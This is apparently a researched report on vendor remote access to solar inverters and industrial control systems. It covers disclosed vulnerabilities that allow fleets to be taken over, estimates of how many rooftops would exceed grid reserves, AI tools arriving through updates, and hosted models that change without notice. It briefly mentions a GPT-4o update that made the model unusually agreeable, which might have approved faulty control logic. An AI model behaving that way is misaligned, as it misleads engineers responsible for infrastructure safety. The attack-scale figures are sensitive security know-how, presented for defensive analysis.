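In 2015 the American maker Enphase used the same kind of remote access to steady a power grid. About 12% of residential customers on the Hawaiian island of Oahu had rooftop solar, more than anywhere else in the US. The standards of the time required solar systems to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. This causes little trouble where solar is rare, but on Oahu a tree falling on a line could make thousands of systems shut down at once and worsen the original disturbance.

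Hawaiian Electric, Oahu's utility, wanted the inverters to ride through such dips. According to IEEE Spectrum's *800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*, Enphase and the utility sent new settings to some 800,000 microinverters in a single day. A microinverter is a small inverter that serves one solar panel. Together they made up roughly 60% of the island's distributed solar capacity and could deliver up to 140 MW, nearly as much as the state's largest conventional power plant. Enphase's cloud already exchanged data with each unit every five minutes, so the upgrade only required sending new settings over the existing connection.

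Enphase estimated the saving at tens of millions of dollars in potential upgrade costs. The labour alone makes that plausible, because Enphase had about 25,000 systems on the island, and 20 technicians each visiting eight homes a day would have needed about 156 working days to reach them all.

The remote change could not make these microinverters supply reactive power, which utilities use to raise or lower voltage, because the hardware lacked that ability. But a company that can make 140 MW of solar power more stable in a day can also destabilize it that quickly, or switch it off.

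Companies other than the makers also have this reach. Virtual power plant operators combine thousands of small solar systems and batteries and adjust their output as if they were one plant, and smart-home services often get full access. SolarPower Europe also describes a Romanian case from 2023 in which owners used installers' passwords to disable a mandatory grid function. This stopped utilities from cutting the owners' output when voltage ran high, and the owners earned more. A household with complete control over its inverter can therefore cause trouble for its neighbours, and grid operators have a legitimate interest in keeping some way to control it.

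### How outsiders could take over a fleet

Anyone who can pass for the maker gets the maker's reach. DIVD, the Dutch volunteer researchers, has found several ways to do that.

In 2021, Célistine Oosting, a DIVD researcher, noticed that the solar system at a parental home was sending its data to China. Its maker, Omnik, had gone bankrupt, and a Chinese company, Solarman, had taken over Omnik's systems. *Report DIVD-2022-00009* (Janssen, 2022) describes how another researcher searched a public code-sharing site and found a working login for a Solarman account named "Super Administrator". Anyone logged in to the account could download and replace the firmware of 996,000 solar systems with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

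Solarman changed the password within a week, but in February 2022 the researcher found that the old one worked again. Solarman did not answer DIVD's reports. The account stayed open until July, after the Dutch cyber security centre, the Dutch embassy in China and China's own cyber emergency team had become involved.

Growatt, another Chinese maker, had a flaw that could be exploited without a password. Its cloud let installers transfer a customer's system between accounts without checking that they had any right to it, and anyone could open an installer account for free. DIVD's *Severe vulnerabilities in Growatt portal* (2025) explains that such a user could have claimed any installation on the platform without the owner noticing, and switched it off. Growatt took two months to reply to DIVD, then disabled the transfer function two days after receiving the details. In October 2025 later work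 on the portal undid the fix, and a week after that a researcher found more severe flaws.

These are the worst of many cases. Energy accounted for 47 of the 70 vulnerability cases that DIVD's disclosure team processed in 2025, according to its annual report. DIVD has published more than 80 vulnerabilities in energy devices, and it counts "a few" of them as enough to take over and shut down all of a manufacturer's devices. Most would let an attacker do less. A flaw at the Chinese maker Sungrow exposed messages from customers' devices but did not give control of them. pv magazine's *Dutch hackers report flaws in Enphase IQ Gateway devices* (2024) covers flaws that put a gateway at risk only if it was exposed to an untrusted network, such as the public internet or a home network. Enphase responded the day after DIVD reported them.

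Car chargers have the same weakness. DIVD's *Research unveils 17 new zero-days in EV Chargers* describes flaws that could have let attackers take control of every charger made by iocharger. Sixteen of the 17 had a fix when DIVD announced them.

Other researchers have reached results similar to DIVD's. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* reports flaws in platforms run by Solarman and Deye that together manage about 195 GW worldwide. Forescout's *Sun Down* reports new flaws at Sungrow, Growatt and the German maker SMA. A more recent flaw in APsystems microinverters could have let an attacker coordinate the shutdown of large numbers of them. APsystems learned of it in November 2025 and estimated that a fix would take three months because it had to rework its servers, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026).

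All of this proves that the access exists, but nobody is known to have used it to cause a blackout. SolarPower Europe lists four attacks on the solar industry up to October 2024, none of which came close to causing one. In December 2025, attackers targeted about 30 renewable energy sites in Poland. They left the inverters alone and wiped equipment in the substations that connect the sites to the grid, pv magazine reports. They may have found the substations an easier target, and a defence that covered only inverters would not have protected the substations.

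### How many rooftops would exceed Europe's reserve

Whether a takeover of one maker's inverters could destabilize a continent's grid depends on how much power they supply and how much sudden loss the grid can absorb. DNV used inverter shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023 to estimate how much power each maker's inverters supply. It assumed that each maker could reach 70% of its units, directly or through updates, and concluded that seven makers could each manipulate more than 10 GW and thirteen more than 5 GW. Huawei, the largest, had shipped 114 GW.

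These counts are uncertain. Taking 70% of the shipments in DNV's chart gives six makers above 10 GW and twelve above 5 GW. A bigger problem is that DNV applied the 70% to every inverter, although it says elsewhere that makers usually lose direct access to large solar farms. If only rooftop inverters count, and each maker's sales are split between rooftops and solar farms in the same proportion as the whole market's, the capacity Huawei can reach falls from about 80 GW to 52 GW, and only four makers stay above 10 GW, though twelve would still be above 3 GW.

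That last figure matters because the grid keeps a limited reserve for sudden failures. When a large power station stops, the frequency falls, and generators and batteries that hold some capacity back respond automatically within seconds. Continental Europe sizes this reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, according to the *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association. ILR (2025), the Luxembourg regulator, describes that loss as the worst combination of outages that the operators expect. ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* records that the operators amended the article on sizing in December 2025, so the figure is best read as about 3 GW.

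At 8 kW per home, it takes 375,000 homes to supply three gigawatts. That 8 kW falls between the average system sizes in two of the cases above. Enphase's 140 MW on Oahu was spread across the roughly 25,000 systems it reported there, or about 5.6 kW each, and the systems behind Solarman's leaked password averaged about 10 kW.

| Size of each system | Homes needed for 3 GW in full sun | Homes needed at half output |
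|---|---|---|
| 5.6 kW (Oahu, 2015) | about 536,000 | about 1,071,000 |
| 8 kW | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| 10 kW (Solarman, 2022) | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Three gigawatts is less than 3% of what Huawei had shipped to Europe by 2023, but nearly a quarter of the 13 GW Growatt had shipped. Someone exploiting the flaw in Growatt's portal would therefore have had to claim a great many systems and act around midday in good weather. Solarman's 10 GW was spread across the world. Janssen gives counts for only two countries on the continental grid, 42,000 systems in the Netherlands and 7,200 in Germany. Together these come to about half a gigawatt, which the reserve would easily cover.

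Losing 3 GW would not automatically cause a blackout. The 2023 trip in France removed 2.66 GW, and the frequency stayed well above the level at which the grid starts cutting off customers. The grid was also quite resilient to sudden losses in DNV's simulations. DNV estimated that a cascade becomes likely at roughly 10 GW, but called for more research on the number. Experts quoted by Reuters, however, thought that control of 3 to 4 GW would be enough to cause widespread disruption.

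Grids can also fail for reasons other than frequency. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. Three groups of generators, mostly wind and solar, disconnected within 20 seconds. The losses listed in ENTSO-E (2026) add up to about 2 GW, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a total of more than 2.5 GW a moment later, still within the continental reserve. The grid operators traced the collapse to excess voltage. Some of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and tripped others.

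Inverters that can supply reactive power can also change the grid's voltage. DNV warns that repeatedly switching large numbers of them at the same time could make voltage swing fast enough to trip other generators, though it could not say how far the grid's own controls would counteract this. An attacker who concentrated on one region might therefore need far fewer than 375,000 homes. The calculation gives a fair idea of when a fleet becomes a problem for the whole continent, but it is a poor guide to what is safe locally.

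### Why owners accept the connection

Remote access also protects against some of the dangers it creates. When Growatt disabled its faulty transfer function, it protected every customer at once without any action on their part. CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters* (2025) lists two flaws that EG4 likewise fixed in 2025 with no action by users, while others had to wait for new hardware. The same advisory tells owners to keep control devices off the internet, but a household that did so would also cut off any fix that has to reach the device itself.

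Without remote updates, most small systems would probably never get a fix. DNV found that updates are uncommon among low-cost makers, and that installers are under little pressure to apply them except on more expensive brands. Remote diagnosis also saves a visit when the problem is a setting. The data that equipment sends back has uses beyond repair. In 2015, Hawaiian Electric had a long queue of customers waiting to connect solar panels, and Enphase's data on grid conditions in every neighbourhood helped the utility clear it.

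These benefits justify some connections better than others. Faster repair needs a support session and perhaps monitoring, and security patches need an update path. None of these benefits needs a licence check that can stop a working machine. A maker that wants to enforce its sales contracts can sue the seller instead.

Fleet commands are harder to judge because the benefit on Oahu came from changing every unit quickly, though a slower schedule would have kept most of that benefit. DNV rates a gradual disruption as less dangerous than a sudden one because the grid's automatic controls have time to respond. A maker could therefore prevent any single command from reaching more than, say, 100 MW of equipment in an hour. Under that cap, the whole Oahu upgrade would have taken an hour and a half. The cap would limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen password, but the maker could still choose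 to remove it.

### Wind and gas plants

The operator of a large power plant can have a supplier's help and still run the plant without it. In March 2022 attackers got into the office systems of Nordex, which makes and services wind turbines, and Nordex immediately cut its communications with the wind farms. Deutsche Windtechnik, a large independent service company, later had to do the same. The turbines kept running in both cases. According to SolarPower Europe, this was because neither company was the operator, so the operators still had their own means of control.

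If the manufacturer also runs the wind farm from its own control centre, cutting its link to the turbines leaves the farm without its operator. The turbines then have only their local controls, as they would after losing a cloud control centre, unless the owner has kept another way to connect to them.

Makers of large gas turbines commonly monitor them from their own centres under long service contracts. The maker compares temperatures and vibration across many similar machines and can warn one plant of a fault it has seen at another. The contracts are private, so it is harder to establish how often the maker can also start, stop or retune a turbine. If the link only carries readings, a plant that loses it also loses early warnings and advice, but can keep running for some time.

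If makers controlled gas turbines remotely, an intruder would need only six connections, because six 500 MW units supply as much power as the 375,000 homes. Unlike a household, a plant usually has control-room operators who can disconnect the maker and run the turbine themselves, as long as the owner keeps them there.

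## How AI features arrive through updates and hosted services

An operator can end up with AI in a control system without deciding to automate anything. Suppliers deliver new features as well as repairs through the connections they keep to their equipment, and they increasingly build those features on machine learning. Some features answer engineers' questions, while others write the programs that run pumps and breakers or adjust the equipment directly.

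### Four routes into a control system

A utility could receive an AI model in a routine firmware update to a PLC it already owns. Some PLCs run small models, for example to balance loads. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine national agencies warn that some built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, so the update could also connect a self-sufficient controller to an outside network.

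AI features can also arrive through the software engineers use to write a PLC's logic and load it onto the controller. Siemens calls its version TIA Portal. Rockwell Automation, a large American PLC maker, offers FactoryTalk Design Studio, which runs in a web browser. Rockwell says an advantage of such cloud software is that new features "automatically become available to the user". Because nothing has to be installed at the plant, nobody there has to approve an installation.

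A utility with an analytics subscription often starts by sending out readings and getting advice back. For example, a pump-scheduling service might email the operator a recommended tank level each morning. Later the supplier offers to send the recommendation straight to the SCADA server, and someone at the utility ticks a box to accept. The pumps and the contract stay the same, but the commands now come from a model in a data centre. If the original link carries data only outward, as the agencies recommend, the new feature won't work until someone builds another connection.

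The last route needs no action by the operator, because the supplier can replace a model that runs on the supplier's servers.

| Route | What changes on the operator's machines | What the operator loses if the supplier's service stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model in device firmware | Firmware version | Nothing, if the model runs in the device and needs no connection |
| Assistant in engineering software | Program version, or nothing if the tool runs in a browser | Help with writing and explaining control code |
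| Analytics service that begins to write set-points | A permission, and perhaps a network rule | New set-points, while equipment stays on the last ones |
| Hosted model replaced by the supplier | Nothing | Whatever the tool did |

### Tools that advise, write code and act

Rockwell's assistant, FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot, runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform and requires no download, according to a November 2024 Rockwell release carried by Business Wire. According to Rockwell Automation's help page *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, every user can ask it to explain an error code or a product feature. Customers on the "Core" plan can also enable "Project Access", which lets the assistant read a plant's project, write PLC code, allocate a program to a controller and schedule it to run. The assistant can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it.

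The same product also loads code onto machines. In Control Global's *Let generative AI be your design Copilot*, a Rockwell speaker described version 2.0, due in January 2025, as the first to let users go "directly from cloud to controller". Version 2.05 added "Plan & Build AI Agents" that work from specifications, drawings and device lists. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Release Notes* (2026), issued in August for version 2.06, describe a web-based tool that deploys projects to two of the company's main controller families and monitors them. The assistant and the deployment function are therefore in the same browser window, separated by an engineer's decision to deploy.

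Version 2.06 also made that decision easier. Rockwell Automation's *System features* lists a function that deploys a project to an emulated controller, so an engineer can test AI-written logic without running it on a real machine. Another function discards unintended changes to safety code. However, according to Rockwell Automation's *Functional changes*, the AI agent no longer accepts the older Word and Excel file formats, so plants that kept their device lists in those formats had to convert the files to keep using the feature.

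In late 2025, Siemens demonstrated a beta version of its Engineering Copilot TIA, an assistant that generates and modifies parts of a project from plain-language instructions (Automation World, *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks*, 2025). In April 2026 it launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. Siemens says the agent checks its own output against the project's requirements and repeats the work until it is ready for an engineer to review. More than 100 companies in 19 countries had tried the agent by the time it launched.

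On 17 June, Siemens (2026) added two abilities to the agent's standard subscription at no extra cost. The agent can now read electrical design files and add the devices it finds to a project, and it can generate a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine. By June, a customer who had subscribed in April for help with code had a tool that could lay out the whole control system.

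Siemens advertises the agent as AI that "acts, not just advises". *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (Siemens, 2026) describes it as independently designing, programming and monitoring automation tasks. Most of this work happens in the engineering project on a computer, and an engineer still reviews the result before it reaches a machine. For the question of fallback, the tools that matter are those whose output moves equipment without that review.

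| What the tool does | Examples from 2025 and 2026 | Who stands between the model and the machine | What a bad output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Rockwell's Copilot without Project Access, predictions of equipment failure | An operator or engineer, who can ignore it | Misleads someone who trusts it |
| Writes control code | Rockwell's Copilot with Project Access, Siemens' Engineering Copilot TIA and Eigen agent | The engineer who reviews and loads the code | Leaves a fault in the PLC until someone finds it |
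| Acts on equipment | Models in PLCs that balance loads, analytics that write set-points | Nobody, unless the operator has set limits | Moves the equipment at once |

### How a hosted model changes without a trace

Siemens sells its engineering copilot as a managed service, supplying both the AI services and the cloud infrastructure. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a set of Siemens slides, includes a diagram with a customer side and a Siemens side. In the diagram, a program called an orchestrator passes each request to one of several language models, labeled only "XY" and "YZ". The engineer doesn't need to know which model answered, and the supplier can change the model.

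Suppose the utility with the 30-foot water tower uses a tool of this kind. Its pumps stop when the water reaches 29 feet.

1. In January an engineer asks for logic to handle a lost signal from the level sensor. The tool sends the request and part of the project to the supplier's servers.
2. The orchestrator adds the supplier's own standing instructions and some pages from the manuals, then passes everything to a language model.
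3. The model returns code that stops the pumps after five minutes without a reading. The engineer checks it and loads it onto the PLC.
4. In March the company that hosts the model retires that version, and the supplier's service moves to its successor.
5. In April the engineer makes the same request for a second tower. The new model returns code that keeps using the last reading it received.

Both programs would run, and both look sensible on a screen. But if the signal fails at 26 feet while the second tower is filling, its PLC keeps reading 26, never registers the 29-foot stop level and lets the tower overflow. If the pumps stop instead, the town may drain the tower. An engineer has to choose between the two programs for each site, and may not realize that the tool's answer has changed since January.

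When a supplier replaces an AI model on its own servers, the program on the engineer's workstation keeps the same files and version number. The operator gets a new version number for the model only if the supplier decides to publish one. An ordinary software fix, by contrast, changes the program's version number. Under the scheme in Siemens' *TIA Portal V21 Updates* (2026), the first hotfix changes the version from 21.0.0.0 to 21.0.0.1, and the first regular update changes it to 21.0.1.0.

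A new model does not rewrite logic that is already in a PLC, so the January code is unaffected. For tools that write code, the change affects only new work, and a careful review can catch it. A service that writes set-points lacks this protection, and its pumps could start to run differently on the day of the change.

### How often hosted models change

Under Microsoft's published timetable, a generally available model that it hosts lasts 18 months, after which the service stops accepting requests for it. Customers on standard deployments then move to a successor automatically. On 31 March 2026, GPT-5.1, a model from the next generation, replaced two versions of GPT-4o. A PLC that stays in service for 15 years would be in use for the lifetimes of ten such models, one after another.

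A customer can decline the automatic upgrade, but its deployment then stops working on the retirement date, and Microsoft grants no extensions. Microsoft notifies the owners of subscriptions that use the model at least 60 days ahead, and it usually offers the successor for testing about 90 days ahead, which gives a supplier time to compare the two. But if an equipment maker builds an assistant on Azure, the maker presumably owns the subscription, so the utility would learn of the change only if the maker passed the notice on. Rockwell's feature list for version 2.06 names no AI model.

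Models also change between these planned dates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Endpoints are the addresses at which providers serve models. They flagged 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those they watched, at seven of ten providers. The test compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after a date. It can detect a single step of further training, so users might never notice some of the changes. It cannot distinguish a new model from the old one running on new hardware.

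*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) tracked six models using a code that OpenAI attaches to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months and 69,600 observations, all six models changed configuration, including versions with a date in their names, which customers choose because they expect them to stay fixed. A changed code shows that something behind the model's name has changed, though the answers may be just as good.

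At least one update made a model's answers worse. In April 2025 a training update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. An engineer who asked an assistant built on it to check control logic that week might have been told that faulty logic was fine.

Suppliers can also alter a tool without changing the model, by editing the standing instructions sent with every request. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

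A plant could watch for such changes itself, though few of the published methods suit an engineer with only a chat window. Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it needs the word scores, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the scores by finding prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so that a small change to the model can shift its replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) has the simplest approach to copy, which is to send the same set of ordinary-language prompts repeatedly and compare the replies.

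An engineer could keep twenty requests with known good answers, including the lost-signal case, and repeat them every month. Each request would need several tries, because the same model's answers can vary in wording. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn that a provider could tune a new configuration to match the old one on questions the provider expects. This is more of a concern for auditors than for a utility that writes its own questions and keeps them private.

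### What a CIP-010 change record covers

CIP-010, one of NERC's mandatory security standards, requires large North American power companies to keep a formal record of changes to their control systems. In September 2026, Keirsten Brager argued in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a supplier's model update can change an AI tool without changing that record. Ampyx sells advice to utilities, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its claim is easy to check against the standard.

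NERC's *CIP-010-4* requires a utility to write a baseline for each system the standard covers. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware and any commercial or open-source software, with version numbers for both, as well as custom software, open network ports and security patches. To depart from the baseline, the utility must authorize and document the change, confirm that the system's security controls still work, and update the baseline within 30 days. For the systems with the greatest potential effect on the grid, it must also test the change beforehand and check for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

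The claim holds for a hosted model. The workstation in the water-tower example keeps the same operating system, software, ports and patches from January to April, as would one at a power company. A utility could follow the whole procedure and still record nothing, because NERC doesn't require it to list software on a supplier's servers.

A model that arrives in firmware is different, because the baseline lists the firmware version. The utility has to authorize that update, but the checks that follow cover security controls such as passwords and open ports, so a PLC could pass all of them with a model that balances loads badly. An analytics service that starts to write set-points changes the baseline if it needs a new port or a new program on a covered system, but it may not if it uses an existing connection.

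FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised security standards in March, including NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which drops the baseline list. A utility will instead have to authorize any change that alters how a NERC-required security control behaves, and the utility decides which changes do. Advice on pumps or breakers is not a security control, so an unannounced change to an engineering assistant still won't need authorization. The utility will have to authorize any new way for a service to get through the network perimeter, which covers some analytics subscriptions better than the old list did.

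The new wording could also cover hosted models that detect malicious software. If a utility relies on a cloud service for this and the supplier replaces the model, the security control behaves differently even though no version number has changed. The utility would arguably have to authorize that change, which it can't do unless the supplier discloses it.

A newer standard, CIP-015-1, adds monitoring inside the control network. *A Tale of Two Baselines*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, contrasts CIP-015-1's baseline of normal behaviour with the list of components in CIP-010-4. Such monitoring might detect that a service that used to read data has begun to send commands. It would be unlikely to detect a change in the service's advice if the messages were about the same size and used the same encrypted connection.

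Many operators don't have to keep these records, because CIP-010-5 exempts companies whose systems all fall below NERC's "medium impact" level. The cloud-based control centres that Alrich counted were all below that level, so companies that already run the grid from a cloud are among the least likely to be required by CIP-010 to record changes. NERC's rules don't cover waterworks or factories.

Brager suggests that utilities go further than the standards by listing every AI tool, including those outside the scope of CIP, with its data sources and permissions. They would then decide which changes to models, prompts or supplier features need approval. A utility can do most of this on its own, but it still has to persuade the supplier to announce a new model before switching to it.

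### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, with contributions from the oil company BP and several security firms. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents. Its voluntary advice covers understanding AI, deciding whether to use it, governing it, and building in oversight and failsafes. A central point is that operators should add AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks, according to a press release from the US National Security Agency, one of the nine (NSA, 2025).

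The agencies advise operators to use contracts to manage AI that arrives inside purchased equipment. Operators should require explicit details of every AI feature, a list of software components, and information on where each model runs. They should also ask whether the product can work on site, or without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. The contract should set the conditions for switching AI features on and off, "with control given to the operator", and require suppliers to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. That reporting duty would probably not cover the April change at the second water tower, since the supplier would regard the new model as an improvement.

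To return to traditional automation or manual control as the agencies ask, operators should set thresholds in advance, so that the system defaults to non-AI control when the model's performance drops below a safe level. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. In the water-tower example, a scheduling model that set a target level of 35 feet in a 30-foot tank would trip such a threshold, and the pumps would return to their fixed starting and stopping levels.

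The agencies are most wary of AI that acts directly. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies want to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved in the decision. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills, and that those who rely heavily on AI may miss a hazard that the AI missed. They propose written procedures and training in checking the AI against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the workers' own senses. Regular practice without the AI would protect manual skills more directly, but the agencies set no schedule for it.

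The main weakness is that much of this depends on the supplier's consent. A national grid company may be able to negotiate an off switch into its contract, but a town of 5,000 people that buys the same PLC probably has to accept the standard terms. The agencies seem to hope that if enough operators ask, suppliers will change their products for everyone.

### How far the suppliers' answer goes

According to suppliers' own documents, however, most of their AI features advise rather than control, customers can choose whether to use them, and some can run on site. Rockwell keeps Project Access off until someone enables it and bars its assistant from changing safety code. Siemens has an engineer review the agent's work. According to Siemens (2025), customers can run TIA Portal on their own premises, by subscription or in the cloud. *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot* reports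 that the company also planned to sell its Industrial Copilot for Operations, a separate assistant, as a package of hardware and software for the customer's site.

The reply is strong for day-to-day operation. If Rockwell's or Siemens' engineering assistant became unavailable, every PLC would keep running its existing logic. Neither assistant is in the control path of a running pump, so switching one off in an emergency would slow engineers down but would not stop the water.

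A customer can install TIA Portal in its own building, but the Engineering Copilot that works alongside it is a managed service in Siemens' cloud. Running a model on site would prevent the vendor from replacing it without notice, because the model would change only when someone installed a new one. The model would also keep working when the plant cut its outside links. But the plant would have to buy and maintain the hardware, and its model would soon fall behind the hosted ones.

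Nobody appears to have published figures on how often operators can switch off the AI features in their control systems, and the nine agencies give none. The product documents show that operators have the choice in some cases, such as Project Access, but not how many customers use it or whether a device with a model in its firmware works properly with the model disabled. A survey that asked operators to list their AI features and try turning each one off would be more informative than product descriptions.

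Even a purely advisory tool can make a plant harder to run without it. Siemens reports that new engineers at a large automotive line builder used to spend weeks learning how a project was put together. With the Eigen agent, they could ask which blocks of code controlled a given station, and their training took days. But those weeks also taught engineers to find their way around the code unaided. If a PLC failed during a month of isolated operation, the plant would need someone with that skill and engineering software that runs without the internet. A plant that had moved all its programming into a browser would lose both the assistant and the editor.

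## What stopped and what kept running when outside systems failed

Since 2022, a satellite network, a security product and one of the largest public clouds have each failed while industrial customers relied on them. An attack in Poland also cut grid operators off from some 30 wind and solar farms. In most of these events the equipment kept running, but its operators lost the ability to monitor or control it. In a few, production stopped. The outcome depended mainly on which computers failed and how much outside information the process needed to keep running.

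### Wind turbines without a satellite link

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops entered Ukraine, a cyberattack knocked out service on the communications satellite KA-SAT. The German turbine maker Enercon said in a statement on Evwind that it lost its connection to 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a combined capacity of about 11 GW. Wind farms without mobile coverage commonly use satellite links for monitoring and control, according to pv magazine's *Satellite cyber attack paralyzes 11GW of German wind turbines* (2022). Neither Enercon nor the farms' owners ran the network, so they could not repair it.

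Enercon's service staff lost most of their remote monitoring and control, but the turbines kept running in automatic mode, each regulating itself. *War highlights energy systems vulnerability* (Niranjan, 2022) reports that nobody could reset them remotely. A turbine that shut down on a minor fault would therefore have stood still until a technician arrived. If each turbine had needed one reset a month, Enercon would have had to make about 190 visits a day.

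Grid operators were better placed. Euronews (2022) reported that Germany's cyber security agency expected no effect on grid stability because the operators had redundant means of communication. Those links evidently did not rely on the satellite, so they were an independent control path in this failure.

Many sites stayed cut off for weeks. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that by 22 March, 26 days into the outage, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and had 618 left to reconnect. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that by 19 April, day 54, it had reconnected 1,217 farms and more than 95% of the turbines. Its service teams worked around the clock, and the company looked for other ways to reach the turbines.

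The long outage did little harm because Enercon had designed the turbines to keep running without a signal. Continental Europe's reserve covers a sudden loss of about 3 GW. If the turbines had stopped when the link dropped while producing more than roughly 27% of their capacity, the grid would have lost more than that.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intrusions on individual computers. Windows machines that received it crashed. The error hit more than 8.5 million Windows users, and the disruption lasted days, according to Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike's CEO Says 97% of Sensors Hit by Outage Back Online* (2024). CrowdStrike produced a fix quickly, but someone had to restart each crashed machine and delete a file by hand.

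The failure had almost no effect on the US power grid. Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart (2024) report in *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* that no electric utility had a physical impact and few had IT problems. On the day of the failure, six regional grid operators said the grid was running normally, according to the trade news service Public Power Current. One of them, ISO New England, had already restored some internal systems that the failure had disrupted.

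One explanation is that many of the basic control and safety devices on Purdue Level 1 are purpose-built machines that a bad Windows update could not reach directly, according to the *Cyber Security Newsletter Compendium* (2024) from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. A consultant writing on Energy Central instead credits the utilities' caution. NERC's rules required utilities to test such updates before installing them, and automatic updates were not allowed.

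The consultant's argument is incomplete because, as EPRI notes, CrowdStrike announced customer controls over the delivery of this type of update only after the failure. A utility running Falcon with a live internet connection may therefore have had little chance to hold the update back. More likely, few control-room computers had both the software and the connection. Alrich regrets the obstacles that NERC's rules create for cloud-based security tools, but those obstacles probably helped that day.

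The consultant adds that even a large outage in a control centre would probably not have cut off anyone's power, because utilities keep fully redundant backup centres. But if both centres had run Falcon, the same update would have hit both, and the power supply would have depended on the controllers in the substations.

Some of Tesla's factory lines stopped. *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024) quotes an internal email that listed "servers, laptops and manufacturing devices" among the crashed machines. Business Insider reports that machinery at the plants in Austin, Texas, and Sparks, Nevada, displayed error messages and that Tesla sent some of the night shift home early, though not every line seems to have stopped. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, wrote that "we" had deleted CrowdStrike from all systems, without specifying which of his companies he meant.

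The PLCs on those lines probably still held their programs. But a car factory also uses ordinary computers, for example to tell a station which version of the car is coming next, and a PLC can't do much without that information. EPRI advises operators to test even routine content updates and install them in stages. It notes that an update from McAfee, another security company, caused a similar but smaller outage on Windows XP in 2010.

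### Cloud outages in 2025

On 20 October 2025 an AWS failure disrupted hundreds of companies for about 15 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). The stored data was safe, but for several hours applications could not find it. Alrich notes that the most visible failures were in services that AWS's customers sell to others, so people with no AWS contract lost them too.

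The documented effects on industrial sites mostly concern monitoring. AlsoEnergy, which sells monitoring for solar plants, could not properly take in its customers' readings. According to its notice, copied in Pingoru's *AlsoEnergy incident* (2025), the problem lasted 2 days and 5 hours, more than three times as long as the AWS outage. A solar plant doesn't need AWS to generate power, so the plants presumably kept running under their own controllers. An owner who wanted current readings would have had to get them on site.

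Cambium Networks' *Missing Data in cnMaestro Cloud caused by AWS Outage* warned North American users of its network management service that up to 14 hours of data, including events and alarms, might be permanently lost. Cambium makes wireless equipment of the kind that can link remote sites. If a radio at a pump station had failed during those hours, the utility might have received no alarm and might later have found no record of the failure.

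Carmakers had more at stake. Volkswagen connects 43 plants through a production platform on AWS with more than 1,200 AI applications, and BMW has moved manufacturing databases there, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *The Vulnerabilities of Connection*. Volkswagen uses the applications to control quality and optimize production. A plant that loses such tools can keep building cars for a while, but it has to inspect them another way. Evidence that the outage stopped a particular production line is much harder to find than evidence that carmakers depend on AWS.

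Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had a large outage in November 2025. DIVD cites it, along with the AWS failure and a Microsoft outage in January 2023, as an example of the risk from the energy sector's reliance on a few shared platforms, but names no plant that the Cloudflare outage disrupted. If a supplier's web portal depends on Cloudflare, a similar outage could leave an operator unable to monitor or control a site even while the site's machines and the supplier's servers were all working.

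DIVD also worries that if energy-intensive factories came to depend on the same cloud, an outage could stop them together and remove a large part of electricity demand at once. The surplus power could push voltage or frequency beyond the limits at which protective equipment disconnects, and in the worst case the disconnections could spread.

### The attack on Polish wind, solar and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland to the grid, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber emergency team. The regional grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, although no supplier's service had failed. The turbines and panels kept generating.

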